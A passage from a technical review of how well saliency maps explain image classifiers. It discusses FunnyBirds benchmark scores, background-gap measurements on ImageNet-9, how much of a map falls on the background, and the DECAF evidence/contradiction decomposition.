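The correlation uses only ranks, so a small mistake can lower the score as much as a large one. Suppose removing the wings lowers the logit by 8, the beak by 5, the eyes by 0.2 and the feet by 0.1. Ranking the beak above the wings would mislead a user more than ranking the feet above the eyes, but either swap lowers the map's score by 0.05.

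The third dimension, contrastivity, tests whether the map changes with the class it is supposed to explain. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues pick two other species, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The bird shares, say, its beak and tail with the first and its wings and feet with the second. The map for $c_1$ should give the beak and tail more than the map for $c_2$ does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet:

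$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[A_1(c_1) > A_1(c_2)\big] + \big[A_2(c_2) > A_2(c_1)\big]$$

$A_j(c)$ is the total score that the map for species $c$ gives to the two parts shared with $c_j$. This target sensitivity test includes only birds for which removing the shared parts affects the two logits in the expected way. Random part scores would again get 0.5.

Background independence concerns the network and needs no map. It is the share of background objects $b$ for which

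$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus b}) < 0.05\,|S_c(x)|$$

where $x_{\setminus b}$ is the picture without the object. Without this measure, a network that responds to the whole picture could make a map that highlights the whole picture look good.

### What the scores mean

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows half of them and also gives the correctness score converted back to a mean correlation. The average is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

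| Map | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Mean correlation | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
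| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| RISE | VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| LIME | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0 (undefined) | none | 0 (undefined) | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| BagNet's own map | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

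BagNet has the highest average, perhaps because, as in the ImageNet test, it handles small pieces of the image largely independently. Integrated Gradients has the highest average among the methods that work on all three standard networks. But RISE has a higher mean correctness score over those networks (0.69 against 0.64), so a user who cares mostly about the order of importance would choose it over Integrated Gradients.

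Hesse and colleagues call correctness a weakness of every method they examined. The methods tend to find the important areas, but don't reliably show which of them matter more. Hesse and colleagues add that a map may be too crude a summary of what the network does. The weakness is clearer when the scores are converted to correlations. A score of 0.59 means a correlation of only 0.18. The mean correctness is 0.65, a correlation of 0.30, for the 20 combinations that remain after leaving out LIME and ProtoPNet, a network whose published score contained an error.

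*DECAF* (You, 2026) confirms the conversion. Rerunning RISE on the released networks gave raw correlations of 0.115 on ResNet-50, 0.452 on VGG16 and 0.576 on ViT-B/16, and scores within 0.005 of the published ones.

On the standard ResNet-50, all five methods with a defined correctness score got between 0.53 and 0.59. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the correctness of Integrated Gradients changed by 0.022 when Hesse and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50, and by 0.032 when they used 2,500 test images instead of 500.

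A further measurement by You may partly explain why ResNet-50 is so difficult. You ranked the parts by the size of their effect on the logit, ignoring its direction, and compared this with the benchmark's ranking. The correlation was 1.000 on VGG16 and 0.983 on ViT-B/16, but only 0.757 on ResNet-50, probably because removing some parts raises ResNet-50's logit. The benchmark ranks such parts last, while a ranking by size can put them near the top. If so, even a map that reported the exact size of every effect but not its direction would score only 0.88 on ResNet-50, and maps that discard signs start at a disadvantage. Taking absolute values lowered the correctness of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 from 0.59 to 0.53, while raising it slightly on VGG16.

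### Zeros that are not results

LIME's averages, between 0.29 and 0.30, are the lowest in the full results. Hesse and colleagues treated its explanation as a map with two values, important and unimportant, so it had no part scores to rank, although a map made from LIME's coefficients would have had them. They entered 0 for correctness and contrastivity and included both zeros in the average. A correctness of 0 would normally mean that a method ranked the parts in exactly the reverse order for every bird, and even a random order gets 0.5. On completeness, the only dimension they measured for LIME, it scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about as well as Integrated Gradients.

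Attention rollout's score of zero for contrastivity is easier to defend, because its map is the same for every class and so neither inequality in the formula can hold. It still ties with BagNet on correctness, because the single deletion test involves only one species per picture.

ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing patches of it with learned examples called prototypes, had a published correctness score of 0.24, largely because of a programming error. That score means a correlation of −0.52, far worse than a random order would give. Hesse and colleagues had linked it to poor localisation and to similarities that make little sense to people. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński found the error in the released code (*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, 2024). Fixing it raised correctness to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56.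 ProtoPNet's average rises from the published 0.48 to about 0.69.

Opłatek and colleagues also changed how the explanation is converted into scores for each bird part. The original code draws a box around each matching region and fills it with the region's highest value. They argue that the boxes often cover far too much of the bird, and use the underlying similarity values instead. Correctness rose again, to 0.83, higher than any score in the original results, while the three completeness checks fell by 0.04 to 0.07. Changing the conversion alone shifted correctness by more than the gap between the best and worst methods on the standard ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues had warned that there may be no single correct conversion and that comparisons between different types of explanation need caution.

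Some of the evidence against ProtoPNet does not involve part scores. Of 1,000 patches that it matched to a prototype, only 510 showed a part that the prototype also showed, and 26.3 per cent of the patches it extracted overlapped no bird part. A method can therefore rank parts fairly accurately even when the comparisons it offers as reasons make little sense to a person.

### Parts that depend on one another

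Single deletion treats each part's effect as independent of the others. Suppose a network adds 10 to the logit if it detects either the right wings or the right tail, and 2 if it detects the right beak. Removing only the wings or only the tail doesn't change the logit, while removing the beak lowers it by 2, so the benchmark would rank the beak first. The Shapley rule, which also considers birds with several parts missing, gives the wings and tail 5 each and the beak 2. A map with those scores correctly divides the credit among the parts, but it would score lower under single deletion because it ranks the beak last.

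Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model in which each part acts alone, but they argue that most explanation methods also give each feature a single score, so it makes little sense yet to test them on combinations. This simplification is reasonable for testing whether a map reflects the effect of removing one part. But the measured order of the parts' importance isn't necessarily the only correct one, even for a network whose every response is known. The order also depends on altering parts by removing them, and work by You tests maps against other ways of altering a part.

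Another objection is that the birds are cartoons. Hesse and colleagues tried using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the parts, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They still recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on natural images, and later applied the idea of training on images with missing pieces to ImageNet. If a method can't rank five distinct parts of a cartoon bird, there is little reason to trust its finer rankings in a photograph. A good score is weaker evidence of how a method handles photographs, since real objects rarely divide into a few parts with known outlines.

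### How researchers use it in 2026

Researchers now use the benchmark mostly to support new methods. Myana and colleagues ran it on the three released networks and report that ERIG came first or second on every measure. However, the best correctness score of any method on ResNet-50 was 0.615, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, and ERIG scored 0.608. Two other relatives of Integrated Gradients scored 0.440 and 0.437, so their rankings tended to be slightly negatively correlated with the measured one. SmoothGrad had the best correctness on the other two networks but the worst insertion score on all six ImageNet networks in the same paper.

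Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, build maps out of recognisable attributes, such as a yellow beak. Their method had the highest correctness of the six tested on the released ResNet-50, but its score of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. For this test they gave it the five bird parts as its attributes, information that general-purpose maps such as Grad-CAM do not use. Their main text describes correctness as covering only the important parts, which is closer to distractibility, though their appendix gives the right formula. They report a contrastivity of 0.68 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, compared with 0.78 in the original results, so it is not safe to combine scores from different papers.

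Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, use the benchmark to assess a new prototype network, built on the released ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

Domeniconi and colleagues instead use FunnyBirds as a standard for judging metrics that are easier to run. They computed the benchmark's average score for ten attribution methods and checked which metrics agreed with it. ROAD and their own metric, ARCC, agreed best, and average drop agreed least. ARCC is a version of the combined score ADCC that replaces average drop with ROAD. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because FunnyBirds and ROAD both test a map by removing what it marks. Their approach also relies on the average to measure a map's true quality, but Hesse and colleagues doubt that any single score is enough to compare methods properly.

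### Backgrounds with nothing to reveal

The background objects carry no information about the species, so a network can only guess when all five bird parts are missing. Most of the networks learned to ignore the background almost completely, with background independence scores of 0.99 or 1.00. The only exception was the B-cos network, an architecture designed to be explainable, which scored 0.87. Distractibility can therefore penalise a map for marking a background that the network ignores, but the benchmark has hardly any cases where a network relies on the background and the map fails to show it. A method that always suppressed the background would lose almost nothing here, though on photographs it would hide the kind of shortcut that many users want a map to reveal.

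## Do maps agree with measured reliance on image backgrounds?

The backgrounds in FunnyBirds carry no information about the species, but in real photographs the background often indicates what the object is. Fish tend to appear in water, so a network can gain accuracy by learning to recognise water as well as fish. Experimenters can measure how much a network relies on the background by swapping the background behind an object. They can then check whether saliency maps place more of their score on the background for networks that rely on it more.

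### The same object in front of another background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 for such measurements. It groups 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. A program called GrabCut cuts out the objects, and Xiao and colleagues removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They made these variants of every picture:

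| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out | from a picture of the next class on the list |
| Only-FG | cut out | black |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |

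Networks trained only on pictures with the objects removed classified 40 to 50 per cent of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the hole left by the object, since a network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23 per cent of pictures correctly when a box covered the object. The rest shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses it.

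### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues measure a classifier's reliance on backgrounds by subtracting its accuracy on Mixed-Rand from its accuracy on Mixed-Same. This difference, called the background gap, is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also trained a ResNet-50 on IN-9L, which contains all of ImageNet's pictures from the nine classes, about four times as many as the basic training set.

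| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet (%) | Trained on IN-9L (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would be simpler, but it would also count any accuracy lost to flaws in the cut-outs, which have rough edges and sometimes carry traces of their old backgrounds. By that measure, the two networks look almost equally dependent on backgrounds, with a loss of 19.9 points for the one trained on ImageNet and 20.7 for the one trained on IN-9L. Mixed-Same pictures have the same flaws but a background of the right class. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points on them, so most of its total loss has little to do with the class of the background. The IN-9L network loses only 6.4 points on them, and its gap between Mixed-Same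 and Mixed-Rand is more than twice as large.

The subtraction removes the effect of the flaws only if they reduce performance equally in both variants. A network might rely more on the background when the object's outline is ragged, and then the gap on these composites would overstate its reliance on backgrounds in clean photographs.

The gap also combines two effects, because the network loses a helpful background and gains a misleading one. Images with black backgrounds can help separate the two. The IN-9L network classified 84.1 per cent of them correctly, 5.8 points below its accuracy on Mixed-Same and 8.5 points above its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. If a black background were neutral, misleading backgrounds would account for more of the gap than the loss of helpful ones. But black backgrounds also differ from those in the network's training images, so the split is only approximate.

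Across several architectures, Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on IN-9L. They don't know why training on all of ImageNet helps. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

### Worst cases and single pictures

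An average over random backgrounds can hide how many errors a particular background causes. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. One insect background made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects.

The 52 per cent figure is more informative than the 87.5 per cent figure, because the larger number depends on how many backgrounds the experimenter tries. With 450 test pictures per class, the other eight classes could supply up to 3,600 backgrounds for each object. If each background had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the network, at least one would still fool it for about 97 per cent of objects.

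Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual pictures by how the network classified three versions of each:

| Category | Original | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Background and object both required | right | wrong | wrong |
| Background fools the network | wrong | right | wrong |
| Background and object together fool it | wrong | right | right |
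| Background irrelevant | same result as Mixed-Rand | same result as Original | either |

For a network trained on the basic ImageNet-9 set, about 35 per cent of the pictures fell into the two "required" categories. This probably overstates how many pictures need their background, because the sorting compares Mixed-Rand with the original photographs and so doesn't control for the effect of cutting out the object. The same network's accuracy was 86.0 per cent on the originals, 73.8 on Mixed-Same and 53.6 on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the total drop was already present on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class.

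### Other measurements, and newer networks

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided cutting and pasting. They paid workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, then added random noise either to the object or to everything else. Let $a_{fg}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

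$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so the score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object does more harm. A network with an accuracy of 0.9 under background noise and 0.6 under object noise scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. One with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.90 scores slightly higher, 0.08/0.12 = 0.67, although the noise hardly affects it. The score therefore compares the two regions and doesn't show how much either matters in absolute terms.

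Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. ResNets trained to resist deliberately altered images had the lowest scores, well below those of ordinary ResNets. For ships and birds, however, background noise often did more damage than noise on the object.

Adding noise to the background makes the scenery harder to recognise, while swapping in a different background can add clear evidence for another class. A network may therefore tolerate background noise but misclassify a dog shown on a coral reef.

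Recent networks still depend on backgrounds. *DECAF* used the ImageNet-9 variants to audit 72 networks, and *LeVLJEPA* (2026) used them to test three image encoders trained on captioned pictures. The encoders share an architecture but differ in training method. *LeVLJEPA* trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder, using the original ImageNet-9 pictures.

| Training method | Loss on Mixed-Same (points) | Loss on Mixed-Rand (points) | Background gap (points) |
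|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

The paper compares the losses from the original pictures, and its own method, LeVLJEPA, does best on that measure. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the background gap, which is slightly smaller for SigLIP. The 0.2-point difference is too small to rank the two, so LeVLJEPA's lower loss on Mixed-Rand isn't good evidence that it relies less on backgrounds.

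Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between a matching and a random background with a scale. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds whose own objects they had removed. The distance between an object and a background is the distance between the object's class and the class of the picture that supplied the background. They compute it from the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier's last layer uses for the two classes:

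$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The distance between two classes is small when a network recognises them by similar features. Bersch and colleagues averaged the distances over ten classifiers and tested 35 networks on 953,862 composites. Accuracy fell steadily as distance increased for every network, including the image-and-text model CLIP. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the furthest 25 classes than for the nearest 25, with a mean drop of 14.5 points.

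They checked for artefacts more thoroughly than earlier work had. The size, position and outline of the pasted object hardly varied with distance. The mean fall was still 9.9 points after they adjusted for these properties and for the difficulty of each background and each cut-out.

The pattern depends on how distance is defined. When distance was based on the classes' positions in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased. The steady decline also holds only on average. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in scenes of human life than in nature. A mismatch therefore doesn't always make an object harder to recognise, and nobody has yet explained the exceptions.

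*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) shows that accuracy can depend heavily on which background an object is paired with. Compared with a plain grey background, pasting aeroplanes onto clouds lowered the average accuracy of 20 classifiers by 4 points, while pasting them onto buildings lowered it by 51 points. Li used these classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Average accuracy was 43.7 per cent with the hardest assignment and 50.3 per cent with random ones.

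To control for artefacts, Li pasted each object back over its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so pasting alone can affect recent networks too. The check could miss cases where new errors and new successes cancel out.

### How much of the map lies on the background?

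Xiao and colleagues compare two networks' saliency maps for two pictures. One network, trained on the original photographs, had a background gap of 20.2 points. The other, trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds carry no information about the class, had a gap of −0.2 points. The second network's maps highlight more of the object, as expected from its smaller gap. But two pictures are too few to show how often the maps agree with the measurement.

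Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, quantified the comparison by computing the share of a map's total score that falls in the background. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their tests with planted artefacts. *Lost in Context* used 3,602 ImageNet-9 pictures in which the background covers more than 30 per cent of the area, and tested five attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation, FullGrad and ScoreCAM. FullGrad adds up gradients from all layers. ScoreCAM resembles Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients. It masks the image with each of the network's feature maps and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight.

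Their accuracy figures also give a background gap for each network, though they don't report one:

| Network | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| ViT-Base | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |

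Adhikari and colleagues instead average each network's accuracy losses over four changes of background. By that average, EfficientNet (15.0 points) depends on backgrounds about as much as the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L (14.9 points). The two networks' gaps differ because EfficientNet loses more accuracy on Mixed-Same.

With ScoreCAM, the background received less than 40 per cent of the map for the ordinary ResNet-50 and more than 60 per cent for the one trained on IN-9L. At first sight, this is good evidence for the maps, because the network with the larger gap also has the larger background share, and the two networks have the same architecture and saw the same test pictures.

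But the difference doesn't seem to depend on what is in the background. Adhikari and colleagues report that the share stayed above 60 per cent in every condition, including black backgrounds. The difference persists without scenery, so scenery alone can't explain it. The networks also differ in their number of classes, which may affect the class scores that ScoreCAM uses as weights. With only two networks, any measure that differs between them has an even chance of ordering them correctly.

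Adhikari and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the training set. Xiao and colleagues' experiments give little support for this, since the gap hardly changed when they trained on more pictures of the same classes.

### A share that stays the same

For pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the background share was about the same whether the background was the original or came from the same class, a random class or the next class. Adhikari and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods fail to detect irrelevant backgrounds.

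Whether a constant share is an error depends on what the map scores. Suppose the object adds 6 to the logit for "dog" and a lawn adds 2. A map that keeps only positive evidence for "dog", as Grad-CAM does, should give the lawn 2/8, or 25 per cent. If a coral reef replaces the lawn and adds nothing to "dog", the background's share should fall to zero. If the reef instead subtracts 2, a map that scores the absolute size of each contribution should still give the background 25 per cent. A constant share is therefore suspicious for Grad-CAM and similar methods. However, the test is weakened by using pictures that the network still classifies correctly after a swap. The background mattered least in those pictures, so their shares should change less.

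The misclassified pictures fit the measured behaviour better, as their background share was about 20 per cent higher on ImageNet-9. Adhikari and colleagues made each map for the class the network had chosen, and when a swapped background causes an error, the evidence for the wrong class should lie largely in the background. The same paper shows a counterexample, a picture of a sofa for which ResNet-50 predicted scenery, such as a lakeside, while the Grad-CAM map for its top prediction highlighted the sofa.

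The maps' scores on blank backgrounds are harder to explain. When everything except the object was black, more than 30 per cent of the maps' score was still on the background. Results were similar when the background was noise or a uniform average colour, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the methods mistake suppressors for important features. But a background that is black in every picture doesn't vary, so a network can't use it to cancel noise. The network could have learned to use ordinary backgrounds this way, and a gradient map might still show those weights. In the watermark experiments, however, Clark and colleagues concluded that being a suppressor did not strongly affect a feature's score. A simpler explanation is that the maps are too coarse to follow the object's outline.

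### Object size and the map's grid

A ResNet-50 reads a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and ends with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a square object is 160 pixels wide, about half of the picture's area, and its edges run through the middle of the cells. It touches 6 by 6 cells, which cover a square 192 pixels wide. A map that scores those cells equally and gives everything else zero would still put

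$$1 - \frac{160^2}{192^2} \approx 31\%$$

of its score on the background. For an object 64 pixels wide, the same calculation gives 56 per cent. Real maps don't score all these cells equally, and software blurs the edges further when it enlarges the grid. But the example shows that a share of about 30 per cent on a black background can arise even if the map marks only cells that contain part of the object. This can't account for guided backpropagation, whose maps have a score for every pixel.

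The share of a map's score that falls on the background also depends on the object's area. A map with the same score everywhere puts 50 per cent of its total on the background when the object fills half the picture, and 85 per cent when the object fills 15 per cent. A raw share of 40 per cent therefore means little until we compare it with the background's share of the picture.

This also affects the paper's conclusion that object size has no marked effect on how a network uses context. Adhikari and colleagues infer this from similar background shares for large objects, which fill 30 to 50 per cent of the picture, and small ones, which fill less than 20 per cent. Suppose the background share is 40 per cent in both groups. If an object fills 40 per cent of the picture, its pixels score on average 2.25 times as high as background pixels. If it fills 15 per cent, they score 8.5 times as high.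 Equal shares would therefore mean that the maps concentrate far more strongly on small objects.

Moayeri and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared Grad-CAM maps with the outlines of objects. One of their five measures, saliency recall, is the share of the object covered by the brightest pixels that together hold 75 per cent of the score. It was higher for birds and ships, the classes for which the networks were most sensitive to background noise. They attribute this to the measure's bias towards small objects, which a broad bright region can easily cover. They add that such a region may also cover much of the background.

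### Maps and noise tests on the same networks

Their comparison covers more networks than the one in *Lost in Context*. On average, the maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, although the networks had differed widely in the noise test. The ResNets trained to resist altered images had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, yet their maps aligned well with the objects. Someone who judged these ResNets by their maps would have missed their relatively strong sensitivity to backgrounds.

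The maps did better at finding particular problems. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the pictures by how much brighter the saliency map was on the object than around it. The lowest-ranked pictures included ships where the map highlighted the water and birds where it highlighted branches or feeders. Ships and birds had also stood out in the noise test. Maps may therefore help a developer find suspicious classes or scenes even when they can't rank networks. But the published examples are a selection, so they don't show how often a bright background in one picture's map reflects a real dependence on backgrounds.

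### Scores located on the background that come from the object

Even a perfectly fine grid would leave a further difficulty, because a cell deep inside a network doesn't contain information only from the pixels beneath it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, examined five classifiers that average their final grid before choosing a class. The last step is linear, so the image's logits are exactly the average of logits computed separately for each of the $N$ cells:

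$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} Z_{u,v}$$

$Z_{u,v}$ holds the logits the last layer would give to the cell at $(u,v)$ alone. Karjauv counted how often the object's class had the highest logit in at least one cell outside the box around the object, then covered the object and counted again.

| Network | Object visible (% of images) | Object covered (% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
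| EfficientNet | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 90.3 | 37.9 |

In Swin and MaxViT, the two networks that use attention, background cells usually indicated the object's class, but most stopped doing so when the object was covered. A map built from such cells can correctly show where the class evidence is in the final grid and still mislead a user who thinks it shows which pixels the evidence came from. Covering the object also makes the picture unfamiliar, which may explain part of the change. The background cells that still indicated the right class are better evidence that the scenery itself indicates the object's class.

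Evidence can also be on the object without determining the network's answer. Bersch and colleagues found composites for which many patches in the transformer ViT-B/16 favoured the object's class but the network predicted another. A map of the patches' evidence would look reassuring in these cases, even though the answer was wrong. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of them.

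### The same share with a different effect

A map for one class also leaves out the competition between classes, which determines whether a background swap changes the answer. Suppose that in two networks, a dog adds 6 to the logit for "dog" and a suitable background adds 2. An accurate map for "dog" puts 25 per cent of its score on the background in both networks. But in the first network the dog adds nothing to any other class, while in the second it also adds 5 to "carnivore".

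Placing the dog in front of a typical carnivore background adds 2 to the "carnivore" logit and nothing to the "dog" logit. The first network still classifies the picture as "dog", by 6 to 2, but the second now classifies it as "carnivore", by 7 to 6. Only the second loses accuracy, though the two maps for the original picture were identical. The background share and the background gap measure different things, so they can disagree even when both are correct. A map of the difference between two logits would show the competition between the classes, but the user would have to know which rival class to compare.

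### When training moves the map onto the object

Some developers train networks to produce maps that highlight the object, hoping the networks will then rely on it more. In at least one case, the maps and the reliance changed together. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about pictures, rewarding it for maps that highlighted the right place. After this training, noise on the object reduced the model's accuracy more than before, and noise on the background reduced it less.

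*Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trained classifiers with constraints on their maps, and the maps moved towards the objects. But the paper cautions that this doesn't by itself demonstrate less reliance on the background. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* had earlier found that more plausible maps didn't imply less reliance on a shortcut. The noise test makes the *Saliency-R1* result more convincing than a change in the maps alone, because the test measured the model's answers. But the test used pictures from the same collection as the training, so the change may not extend to unfamiliar backgrounds.

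## Can an ImageNet-9 audit tell real reliance from a fragile response?

The background gap compares a network's predictions on complete images. Many saliency methods also run the network on incomplete ones: Integrated Gradients fades the photograph in from black, and RISE hides random parts of it. The background of an incomplete image may strongly affect the network's output even when swapping the background of the complete photograph changes almost nothing. A saliency map built from these outputs could highlight a background that the prediction on the complete photograph doesn't depend on. In *DECAF*, Lei You proposes a way to distinguish this response from real reliance on the background and uses it to audit 72 networks on ImageNet-9.

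### Revealing two pictures in step

Take a picture $x^+$ and a twin $x^-$ that shows the same object on another background. The experimenter starts both from the same uninformative image, such as a blur, and reveals them in matching steps until both are complete. At each step $t$, the response is the difference between the model's scores $q$ for the two half-revealed pictures:

$$r(t) = q(x^+(t)) - q(x^-(t)), \qquad d = r(1)$$

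The final difference $d$ shows how much the swap matters in the finished pictures. It also decides how to classify the earlier responses. If $d$ is at least as large as a threshold $\varepsilon$, ignoring its sign, then responses with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence (E) and responses with the opposite sign count as contradiction (C). If $d$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the whole response goes into a third category, F. In symbols, with $s$ for the sign of $d$, and $a = 1$ if $|d| \ge \varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise:

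$$e = a\,\max(s r, 0), \qquad c = a\,\max(-s r, 0), \qquad f = (1-a)\,|r|$$

E, C and F are the averages of these values over all steps. The paper's name for F is "fragility", but "fragile" means something else when applied to a map, so "endpoint-null response" is a clearer name.

Here are two examples with a threshold of 0.05 and four equally weighted steps.

| Responses | Final difference | E | C | F |
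|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the first row, three responses agree with the final difference and add up to 0.8, or 0.20 averaged over four steps. The opposed response contributes 0.2/4 = 0.05. In the second row, the model responded to the background at intermediate steps, but the response was gone by the end, so all of it counts toward F.

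The classification depends on the order of the responses. If the first four are in the order 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, the final difference is −0.2, and E and C swap values. "Evidence" therefore means only that a response agrees with the last step. A response can count as evidence even if the background pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

### What the theorems prove

E, C and F add up to the average size of the response, which the paper calls Abs. Its first theorem shows that the rule above is the only one that meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the size of the response, F must be zero when the final difference reaches the threshold and equal the full size of the response when it doesn't, and E and C must hold only responses of the matching sign. The proof takes only a few lines because the conditions already contain almost the whole rule. The theorem doesn't show that a sharp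 threshold is the right choice, as the paper acknowledges. A rule that moved response gradually from F to E as the final difference grew would also preserve the total.

The second theorem is that the three parts contain all the information in Abs and sometimes more. They contain all of it because Abs is their sum, and sometimes more because an Abs of 0.2 could be all E, all C or all F. If those three cases were equally likely, a guess based on Abs alone would be right no more than a third of the time.

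To see what C adds, suppose a feature changes the score by 0.4, but the effect disappears or reverses in a quarter of contexts.

| What happens in a quarter of contexts | E | C | Abs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The effect disappears | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The effect reverses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Abs is the same in the first and last rows, and E is the same in the last two, so neither alone distinguishes all three cases, but E and C together do. When the effect is equally large in both directions, C/(E + C) is the share of contexts in which the effect reverses, which is one quarter here.

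### Tests on scenes with known factors

You first tested the three numbers on 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes in which floor colour, wall colour and four properties of an object vary independently, so an experimenter can change one factor and keep the other five fixed. In the main version of the test, both scenes are generated from the same random noise.

To test E, You trained networks to recognise an object's shape in scenes where wall colour usually went with the correct label. Some networks learned the shape and others used the wall. Reversing the link between wall colour and label shows which networks used the wall, because they lose accuracy. Across 52 saved stages of training, this loss had a correlation of 0.936 with the E for wall colour minus the E for shape. The 52 stages come from only eight training runs, but resampling whole runs still gave an interval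 of 0.885 to 0.961.

The test of C used 30 networks and three tasks. With one set of wall colours, the object's colour determined the label in every task. With the other set, the effect of the object's colour stayed the same in the first task, disappeared in the second and reversed in the third. The correlation with how often the labels swapped was 0.961 for C and −0.036 for Abs. This matches the table above, where a reversal leaves Abs unchanged.

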